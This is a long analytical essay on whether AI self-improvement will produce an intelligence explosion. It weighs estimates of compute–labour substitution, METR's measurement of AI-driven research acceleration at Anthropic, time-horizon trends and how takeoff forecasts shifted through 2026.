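Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ, which describes how easily compute can replace staff, at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace staff with compute should buy much more compute per employee, while a company that can't should hardly change the ratio.

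Their first model gave a σ of 2.58, which means companies can very easily replace one with the other. Their second gave −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two models give different results because they use different inputs. The first uses raw compute, which became much cheaper relative to wages. Companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as one would expect if compute could replace staff. The second uses experiments nearly as large as a company's biggest training run. Those runs grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute was getting cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that staff couldn't replace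 them.

Which model is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If runs a thousand times smaller reliably predict what will work at full size, a company can do a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size run. Whitfill and Wu show that this advantage doesn't change σ if it stays constant. But if AI researchers kept getting better at predicting full-size results from small tests, they could keep easing the compute bottleneck.

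More efficient software wouldn't necessarily ease a compute bottleneck. It reduces the compute a given experiment needs, but if companies use it to make their best models more powerful, an experiment that matches those models still takes just as much of their compute.

The data can't settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu relied on one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This implicitly holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which is a large assumption in a model of how companies choose that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite a vastly different estimate, that experiments took nine times as much compute as final training runs.

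Even the first result depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu changed their calculation, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They described their results as qualitatively similar in all their tests, but this change moved σ from above 1 to below it. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would cap research effort at around 300 times its starting level. That would still leave room for a very fast takeoff, so an explosion is possible with σ below 1 if the cap is high enough.

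### Months-long training runs

Some research takes time no matter how many researchers and computers a company has. Training a leading model, for example, can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, efficiency doubles about every two weeks when progress is ten times as fast as today. A three-month run would then span more than six doublings, so the model would be badly out of date before it was finished.

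Ord calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time. He shows that AI can't reach infinite capability by a definite date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Equations like Chan and colleagues' have this shrinkage built in because they treat improvement as continuous.

Takeoff can still be fast if each generation of AI takes a fixed time. If every generation takes three months, and successive generations improve AI by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16, AI improves about a thousandfold in a year. The training time would rule out a singularity, but takeoff could still take only a year or two.

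Eth and Davidson also expect training to get shorter. More efficient algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for training runs and experiments in the past, and companies could use some of that gain to save time. If a company used nine doublings of efficiency entirely to save time, a three-month training run could take about four hours, but the model would be no better than the old one. If it used half of those doublings to save time, the run could take about four days, and the new model would still be trained with 23 times as much effective computing power as the old one.

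Companies can also improve an existing model without repeating its main training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach could go.

Choosing better experiments can also speed up research only so much. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated researchers who test one idea at a time, with every test taking the same length of time. A perfect researcher can be at most ten times faster than an ordinary one who knows which idea will work in 10% of cases and guesses in the rest. The perfect researcher still has to spend time on tests, which intelligence doesn't shorten. Luuk was mainly interested in physical science, where tests are slow. In his simulations, a perfect researcher took about 95 times as long to finish in a physical field as in a digital one.

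This limit would matter less in AI research than in biology, because many AI experiments are short and researchers can run them in parallel. It still means that very intelligent AI couldn't speed up research without bound just by having better ideas.

### Work that only people can do

AI may also remain unable to do some of the research. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and the other 10% took people as long as before, research would be at most ten times faster. For progress to keep accelerating, the part that needs people would have to keep shrinking.

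Tadepalli's model starts from an objection to counting AI researchers as if they were interchangeable. The usual equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same problem applies to counting copies of a mediocre AI.

The model therefore separates efficiency, which determines how much work AI can do on the tasks it has mastered, from capability, which determines what share of tasks it has mastered. If only efficiency improves, the people doing the remaining tasks limit overall progress. When capability alone improves, the same computers must cover more and more tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and the slower of the two limits its speed.

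Tadepalli estimated capability using METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI succeeds at half the time. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software. He then estimated how research work divides into short and long tasks, and concluded that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that still needs people.

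On these figures, the returns are 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold of 1, and 1.07 for efficiency, barely above it, as in the earlier table. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs over plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges he had to choose.

Uncertainty about efficiency growth alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, the largest share of any factor. The capability estimate may be less secure than it seems, because it depends on the pattern among just 15 tasks that take people more than four hours. If Tadepalli had started from one hour instead, each doubling of the time horizon would cover only about 30% of the remaining work. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't show whether limited compute would prevent an explosion.

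AI progress might also speed up for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training process that depends on two sets of algorithms, of which AI can improve only one. Progress accelerates until the set AI can't improve accounts for nearly all the cost. Some improvements also have low limits. If a program uses 50% of a chip's potential, even a far more intelligent AI can't more than double the program's efficiency on that chip.

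They add that AI could become much better at AI research without improving as quickly at other work, because algorithms are easier to test than the results of many other jobs. Algorithmic efficiency would then grow explosively, while AI's broader abilities and its effect on the economy grew more slowly. This would be an intelligence explosion by some measures, but it might take a long time to produce superintelligence.

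Data could cause a similar split. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. This matters less in mathematics and much of AI research, where computers can check a model's attempts, than in biology, where progress may have to wait for laboratory experiments.

### Hardware and money

An r below 1 rules out a self-sustaining software explosion, but it doesn't stop AI progress. Companies can still buy more chips with the money they earn, and AI can help design better ones.

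Davidson's 2023 model includes these routes. It is "compute-centric" because it counts better software as extra computing power, measured by how much computing power the algorithms of 2020 would need to achieve the same result. More of this effective computing power lets AI do more research, which produces better software and chips.

*The AI explosion might never happen* reports that Davidson's median estimate for the climb to full automation was about three years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The upper end is nearly 16 times the lower. Most of the uncertainty about r and bottlenecks was therefore already present in 2023, and the newer studies have done more to explain it than to reduce it.

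In 2026 Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek studied what happens when AI automates software and hardware research together. They found that an explosion is possible even if some tasks stay hard to automate, as long as automation advances quickly enough. But chips still have to be made in factories, so Cunningham and colleagues expect feedback loops that include hardware to be slower than the software loop. These loops could sustain a takeoff over years when software alone would have stalled, but they are unlikely to produce one within weeks.

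### Naam's objection

In September 2026 the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued on the blog Noahpinion that AI's self-improvement loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expected extremely fast progress compared with other technologies, but no sudden explosion, even if AI did all the research.

Part of his evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own work. Without human help, its models completed only 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. METR estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours, so real research seems to be much harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. At 86% per task, an AI would complete all of ten independent tasks only about a fifth of the time.

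This shows that AI couldn't yet do research alone, but not what would happen once it could, which is the case Naam was arguing about. The systems it describes are also changing quickly. According to Chan and colleagues, AI did 1% of Anthropic's research work without close human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August.

Naam's argument from diminishing returns is stronger, because it would still apply after full automation. Published figures can give a gap nearly as large as his. Tadepalli mentions an alternative measure of research effort, weighted two-thirds to compute and one-third to labour. On that measure, effort grows about 3.2-fold a year, which lowers r from 1.07 to 0.8. If compute stops growing and σ is 1, only the labour third of effort can grow as AI improves, so the effective r is about 0.27. It would have to be nearly four times higher for the loop to sustain itself.

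The result depends heavily on the inputs, though. Replacing Tadepalli's efficiency growth with the tenfold estimate shrinks the gap to a factor of about 1.5. If research labor can easily substitute for compute, as in Whitfill and Wu's first model, there may be no gap.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam extended his argument to many AI agents working in parallel. He wrote that experiments show they solve many problems faster, but that adding more agents helps less and less with harder problems. In the research equation, this would make λ low. *Lossy self-improvement*, a post on the blog Interconnects, similarly predicts that more agents will bring more repetition.

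If this pattern holds for AI research, Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 is far too high for copies of one model. But efficiency gains can also produce better researchers, which may matter more than additional ones. Chan and colleagues note that a vast number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius, so counting researchers could understate what a more capable model adds. The experiments on parallel agents held the model constant, but an intelligence explosion would change it.

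Cunningham and colleagues offer the best available reply to Naam, although they weren't responding to him. They calculated that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the actual figure has been about 9% since companies introduced coding agents, with signs that it is rising.

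Naam uses a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that five points on the index correspond to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. To meet the threshold, research productivity therefore has to double each time the time horizon doubles. At 9% a point, productivity rises by only about half with each doubling of the time horizon.

Cunningham and colleagues agree with Naam that the loop is currently too weak, but they find it short by a factor of about 1.7, a gap that a few better models might close. Their estimate of the loop's strength reflects AI that still needs people for much of the work, so it could rise as AI takes over more. However, the estimate relies on engineers' own reports, and they call it a rough calculation. A shortage of compute could also push the figure back down before it reached 15%.

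### Measurements and assumptions

Each of these forecasts combines measurements with assumptions that nobody has tested.

| Input | What researchers have measured | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency | Estimates from about 1.1-fold to tenfold a year | Gains in training efficiency also let companies run more or better AI researchers |
| Growth of research labour | Staff numbers and counts of published authors | These track the amount of useful research effort |
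| λ and β | Values fitted to past research by people | The same values hold with thousands of times more labour |
| Compute for experiments | A few estimates, mostly for recent years | Its share of computing stayed constant |
| Compute for running AI researchers | No public data | Companies could use most of their computers for research |
| Substitution between labour and compute | Two contradictory estimates from 27 observations | A value borrowed from other parts of the economy |
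| Tasks that only people can do | Completion times for a small set of test tasks | Real research has a similar mix of short and long tasks |
| Room left for software to improve | Nothing | r stays above 1 for many more doublings |

The research equation has made the disagreement more precise than it was in 2014. Forecasters still need conceptual arguments to decide whether small experiments can replace large ones, and whether a better model is worth more than extra copies of an old one.

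The same observation can have several explanations. If a company doubles its number of AI researchers and progress hardly speeds up, the researchers may be duplicating one another's work (a low λ) or waiting for computers (a low σ). Buying more compute would help much more in the second case than in the first. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that experts start from such different assumptions about how AI research works that new data on automation may not settle their disagreement.

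## Whether AI progress is already speeding up

If AI already does enough to improve itself, its abilities should be rising faster than before. Checking this takes only test scores and dates, which are much easier to get than estimates of the returns to research. But progress can also speed up because companies spend more or human researchers have a good idea, so a faster trend doesn't prove that AI caused the speedup.

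### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for a speed-up in four measures of AI progress: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into a single scale; METR's time horizon; a combination of several mathematics tests; and WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code and get only five attempts.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a straight line, which means a constant pace, and the fastest was a hyperbola. Another used two straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Companies began releasing reasoning models in 2024.

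A flexible curve will usually fit old data closely even if it predicts badly, so Epoch AI tested how well each curve predicted later scores. It fitted the curve to early scores, such as ECI scores up to June 2024, and measured how far the curve's predictions were from the scores of the next six months. Then it added one more score to the early data and repeated the test.

Assuming a constant pace gave poor predictions for three of the four measures. Across those three, the pair of lines predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models had. On WeirdML, the single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies haven't recently trained their models for such restricted conditions. But WeirdML also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so its data could easily fail to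 show a change in pace.

The test slightly favored the pair of lines because everyone knew by April 2026 that reasoning models had been important. A forecaster in early 2024 wouldn't have known to draw a second line. Still, it is hard to deny that progress in mathematics and programming has undergone some kind of acceleration. It began when AI was doing very little AI research, so this part of the speed-up is poor evidence of an intelligence explosion.

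### Why several curves fit equally well

Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate, because several other accelerating curves also predicted each measure well. For example, suppose an index gains 20 points in two years and 40 in the next two. All four curves in the table pass exactly through those scores.

| Curve | Gain by year 1 | Gain by year 3 | Gain by year 6 | Gain by year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
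| Two straight lines | 10 | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Quadratic | 7.5 | 37.5 | 120 | 200 |
| Exponential | 8.3 | 36.6 | 140 | 300 |
| Hyperbola | 8.6 | 36 | 180 | Infinite |

Over the four years of data, the curves never differ by more than about four points. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro alone is almost seven points wide, so we could hardly tell these curves apart using real scores. Yet their forecasts for four years later range from 140 points to infinity.

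The two straight lines imply that the industry found one better method and then returned to steady progress, while the hyperbola implies that each advance speeds up the next. As with the choice of reference class, which one a forecaster prefers depends mostly on what they believe causes AI progress.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon has influenced forecasts more than any other single measure. METR estimates how long a skilled programmer would need for each of a set of software tasks, then gives AI the same tasks. The time horizon is usually the task length at which the AI succeeds 50% of the time, though METR also publishes a stricter version for 80%. The time horizon has grown exponentially for years, so only a shorter doubling time counts as acceleration here.

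METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Progress in 2025 was therefore roughly 50% faster than before, a smaller speedup than Greenblatt had thought possible for that year.

In January 2026 METR added longer tasks to the test and removed flawed ones, and it then estimated a much faster trend. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts the new pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. Part of the change in the estimate therefore came from a better test rather than from new models. The post also predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. They can't keep increasing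 it that quickly once it makes up a large share of their computing budget.

Forecast dates depend heavily on the doubling time. Getting from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month requires about 7.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, this takes over four years, and at 3.6 months it takes a little over two.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The 15 longest tasks that Tadepalli relied on are far too few to measure well what models can do when they can work for days.

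### METR's study of Anthropic

METR researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace plausible.

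METR had access to much that outsiders normally can't see. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of this information, which includes scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, staff numbers, records of algorithmic efficiency and about 15 interviews with key staff. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

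The main measurement comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, one year brings about as much progress as two years did before.

This number varies with the method of analysis. Alternative methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

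Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic hasn't released and outsiders can't test. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader replotted METR's graph and found that it also fits well with a single jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace. That is still an acceleration, but a smaller one, and the jump would help future progress only if Anthropic could keep finding similar gains.

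OpenAI's figures show a much smaller speedup. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), leading models have gained 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI since August 2025, compared with the 14 that Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024. That is only 17% faster. The comparison is rough, since the two figures come from different versions of the index and the earlier period already includes reasoning models. But OpenAI's researchers also use AI heavily, so if AI assistance had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, one would expect a bigger effect at OpenAI too.

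Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could help other developers go faster.

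These reasons are understandable, but the public has only one noisy graph and has to trust METR about the rest. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who works at METR and took the findings very seriously, also called for far more concrete evidence.

### Why the cause is harder to find

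METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI. Anyone with the scores can calculate how fast they rose, but to explain the rise METR had to estimate how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, which no company has tested by experiment.

METR is confident that training compute wasn't growing any faster than before, which removes one rival explanation. But it thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. That would make any later period look fast by comparison.

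Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with companies ahead of it. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up.

Even with perfect data, "80% due to AI" would be ambiguous, because the effects of different causes multiply together. Suppose AI makes a company 1.5 times as fast and extra staff make it 1.27 times as fast, which together make it 1.9 times as fast. If we count AI first, it accounts for 0.5 of the 0.9 increase, or 56%. If we count the staff first, AI accounts for the rise from 1.27 to 1.9, or 70%.

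The guess matters because forecasters have used it. The AI Futures Project converts METR's conclusions into an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 times. If AI caused only half of the 0.9 increase, the speed-up would be about 1.45 times.

### How much AI helps researchers

METR could also ask staff how much AI helps them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and individual productivity is not the same as the company's productivity.

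To avoid relying on self-reports, Kwa (2026) started from the amount of code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before, Kwa calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagreed. The assumption is a big one, since a coding agent can easily write 300 lines where a person would have written 100.

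In a wider survey that METR (2026) published in May, people reported that AI made them about three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The gap makes sense if they spent some of the saved time on tasks that weren't worth doing before.

METR's controlled trials found much smaller effects. In its early-2025 trial, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. This result is out of date, though people who doubt that AI can speed up its own development have often cited it. METR (2026) estimated that with AI from late 2025, programmers from the original trial took about 18% less time and newly recruited ones took 4% less.

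Both new confidence intervals include zero, so these trials alone don't prove that AI helped. However, some programmers and tasks had dropped out of the experiment, and METR thought the gains could be much larger among them. METR concluded that AI probably was speeding programmers up by then, but that the experiment could no longer show by how much.

Nobody has published a similar trial of the models that companies used in October 2026. Anthropic's 12-fold figure and the trials' 18% figure come from different people using very different models, so both could be roughly right. But METR's first trial showed that programmers' own estimates can be quite unreliable, which is a reason to discount the larger figure heavily.

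### How AI does on real research tasks

Benchmarks favour work that a computer can check, and both Epoch AI and METR warn that AI may have improved less at other tasks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses data on the tasks its researchers give to AI. It estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By type of task, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

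Naam used this data to argue that benchmarks badly exaggerate AI's abilities. He calculated that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Time horizons estimated from index scores are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google figure.

Some of this gap comes from how people measure the tasks. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's researchers are experts in their own work, so the same task may count as three hours on METR's scale and 20 minutes on OpenAI's. That could account for a factor of ten, leaving a factor of three or four.

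The choice of an 80% success rate also matters a lot, because agents fail fairly often even on short tasks but their success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. OpenAI's figures imply a time horizon of around two hours at 50% success, compared with 16 minutes at 80%. The longer horizon may matter more to a company that can cheaply run each task several times and discard the failures, but a company that needs dependable work will care more about the shorter one.

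The level doesn't show how fast AI is improving, because even a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. Naam's more important claim is that the time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had projected. But agents improved rapidly on harder tasks. By October, they did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time had more than doubled in seven months.

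AI may therefore be getting much better at long tasks while still making careless mistakes on short ones. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to AI, which could make the improvement look larger or smaller than it was. Researchers also still supply most of the important ideas. Those who refine OpenAI's models after their main training credited people with all the main ideas for the latest two models. Some who work on the main training had developed ideas together with AI.

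These success rates are weak evidence against METR's conclusion because they describe AI working alone, while METR found that Anthropic's speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting people. An assistant that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if people can spot the failures quickly.

### How the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. In its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. At the end of December 2025 the project published later dates, with autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. Kokotajlo said progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that he already expected dates later than 2027 when the scenario came out.

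Three months later the dates moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. Most of the reasons were measurements, including METR's revised test and new models' scores. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four.

One reason was a judgement he made after Anthropic's Opus 4.6 impressed him. He lowered the 80% time horizon he assumed an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. If time horizons double steadily every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

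In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their forecasting method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, though their forecast dates barely moved. They admit that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They began using AI companies' revenue and the speed-up AI gives programmers as alternatives to time horizon.

The METR report led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues to change their forecast within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they all expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

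Lifland and colleagues reached similar dates by several methods. Three extend a trend without assuming that AI will speed up later progress. The one based on research taste, meaning skill at choosing what to investigate, gives July or September 2027. The one based on Anthropic's figures for how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027, and the one based on staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The project's full model, which does include AI speeding up its own development, gives a median of February 2027 when it is adjusted to match a speed-up of 1.7.

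So most of the move to 2027 came from new data. The theory of self-improvement brought the date forward by only five to seven months compared with the research-taste trend. But the methods aren't independent, because they rely heavily on METR's estimate and on what Anthropic and its staff report.

Under the project's model, a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November had also had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive assumptions. To update the model, the forecasters kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. This is reasonable if the estimate is accurate, but if it is too high, the method discards the most realistic simulations and keeps the extreme ones. Lifland and colleagues accepted that something in their model was wrong but hadn't worked out what.

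Christiano, who had argued in 2018 for a smooth takeoff, also became much more alarmed. In November 2026 he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down, and said that ten years of AI progress could happen in one. Mowshowitz quotes him citing AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science and the recent reports on Anthropic's pace as evidence. In his lectures that month, Christiano said that any probability of AI taking over is a subjective opinion, because no quantitative model or reference class could supply one; his one-in-three estimate is much the same kind of judgement.

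Ege Erdil, who earlier estimated the returns to research in computer chess, still expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released in November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation, but also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

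| Forecast | When a milestone arrives | How long takeoff lasts |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI passes human level in mid-2027 | Under a year, to early 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Autonomous coding in the 2030s | At most about four years, to 2034 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Possibly months, with a 35–65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 |
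| Christiano, November 2026 | One-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year | Possibly ten years of progress in one |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation by 2040 (median) | These dates don't determine it |

Subtracting one central date from another gives only a rough estimate of how long takeoff will last, because the two dates usually move together. If the first milestone arrives two years later than forecast, the second probably will too.

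### Earlier arrival and shorter takeoff

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two conclusions that people had been treating as one. He became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating until AI reaches superintelligence, and he remained unsure whether it will.

He divides the feedback loop into three steps: better AI does more research work, this raises total research effort, and the extra effort produces better AI. METR's findings suggest that the first step is much stronger than he had thought. They are also evidence against the idea that a shortage of compute would stop AI labour from helping at all, but compute could still become a serious bottleneck later. If AI didn't cause the speed-up, progress has become easier for some other reason, which would strengthen the third step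 instead.

Automating research would shorten takeoff even if progress did not keep accelerating. Davidson expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast, so a takeoff that would otherwise last four years would last between 16 months and two years. The ten years of progress in one year that Christiano describes would require a much stronger feedback loop than any METR measured.

The formula for combining labour and compute shows why the current speed-up is weak evidence about the next one. If compute and labour have equal weights and σ is 1, so that one can replace the other fairly easily, AI needs to multiply research labour by only 2.9 to make progress 1.7 times as fast. Multiplying labour by 100 would then make progress ten times as fast. If σ is 0.5, the same speed-up requires 5.7 times as much labour and is already close to the limit, because no amount of extra labour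 can more than double the pace.

This makes the Slack polls less alarming than they seem. If AI had made Anthropic's researchers 12 times as productive, a σ of 1 would imply progress about 3.5 times as fast, well above METR's central estimate. With a σ of 0.5, progress would be 1.8 times as fast, much closer to METR's estimate, and could speed up very little more until Anthropic bought more computers.

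## What data would tell the two approaches apart

The speed-up at Anthropic is compatible both with progress becoming ten times as fast and with progress barely speeding up any further. To choose between the two approaches, forecasters need observations for which the approaches give different predictions in advance. The table compares forecasts based on past cases and measured AI trends with forecasts based on arguments about self-improvement. It leaves out Hanson's growth modes, which are an outside view but predict a change almost as abrupt as the one Bostrom predicts.

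| Observable | Past cases and trends | Self-improvement | Can it decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of a capabilities index as automation rises | Speeds up when methods or spending change, then holds steady | Keeps speeding up as AI does more of the research | Yes, once AI does most of the research |
| Gap between leading and following developers | Stays at some months | Widens, if the leader keeps its gains to itself | Only weakly |
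| Research output at fixed compute | Levels off as AI researchers are added | Keeps rising as AI researchers are added | Yes |
| Time from expert to far beyond expert in new fields | Years, and no shorter in later fields | Shorter in each later field | Yes, for fields that are equally easy to check |
| Some speed-up while AI assists people | Yes | Yes | No, they agree |
| Steady improvement from model to model | Yes | Yes, for Christiano and Davidson | No, they mostly agree |
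| Fast progress where computers can check answers | Yes | Yes | No, they agree |

Faster growth of an index can't by itself tell the two approaches apart. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the best score on its index to April 2024, when AI was doing very little AI research. That acceleration was as large as the more recent speed-up METR measured at Anthropic, so someone who trusts trends can attribute the speed-up at Anthropic to another change of method.

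Data on whether the pace of progress keeps rising as AI automates more research would tell the two approaches apart. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research work by August and has some part in more than 90% of it. Even if AI did its 26% instantly, that alone would make research at most 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 90% instantly, the limit would be ten times. The two forecasts therefore differ little until AI does most of the work. If the index still grew at a constant pace when AI did 90%, that would be strong evidence of some other bottleneck.

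The gap between developers is harder to interpret, because followers learn from leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. They can train on the outputs of American models, reuse efficiency gains that others have already proved, and buy the same training environments for less money. A steady gap could therefore mean that the leader's feedback loop is weak, or that followers quickly pick up its gains.

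A lead measured in months can also stay the same while the leader pulls further ahead in ability. A six-month lead equals 7 points on an index that rises 14 points a year, and 14 points if the index rises twice as fast. Christiano expects a fast takeoff with many companies close together, so the gap is better evidence of who would benefit from takeoff than of how long it would last.

For new fields, the comparison has to allow for how easily a computer can check the work. Both approaches can explain why AI passed the experts quickly in mathematics and why progress is slow in biology, where experiments take time. A fairer test would match fields on these features and see whether AI passes the experts faster in the fields it reaches later. One candidate is research on training AI. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki says he thinks an "avalanche" of advances like the one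 in mathematics could conceivably reach that field as soon as 2027.

### Varying compute and researchers

Research output at fixed compute is the most useful of the four observables, because companies could measure it by experiment now. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that forecasters can't learn much more from existing records. Counting papers on language models, for example, misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections used in transformers, which came from computer vision. The measurement matters because if compute contributes two-thirds of research effort and stops growing, all their estimates of r fall by a factor of three, to below 1.

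One proposed experiment is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group improves AI software. If groups with small budgets did nearly as well as groups with large ones, a shortage of compute would be unlikely to stop a software explosion.

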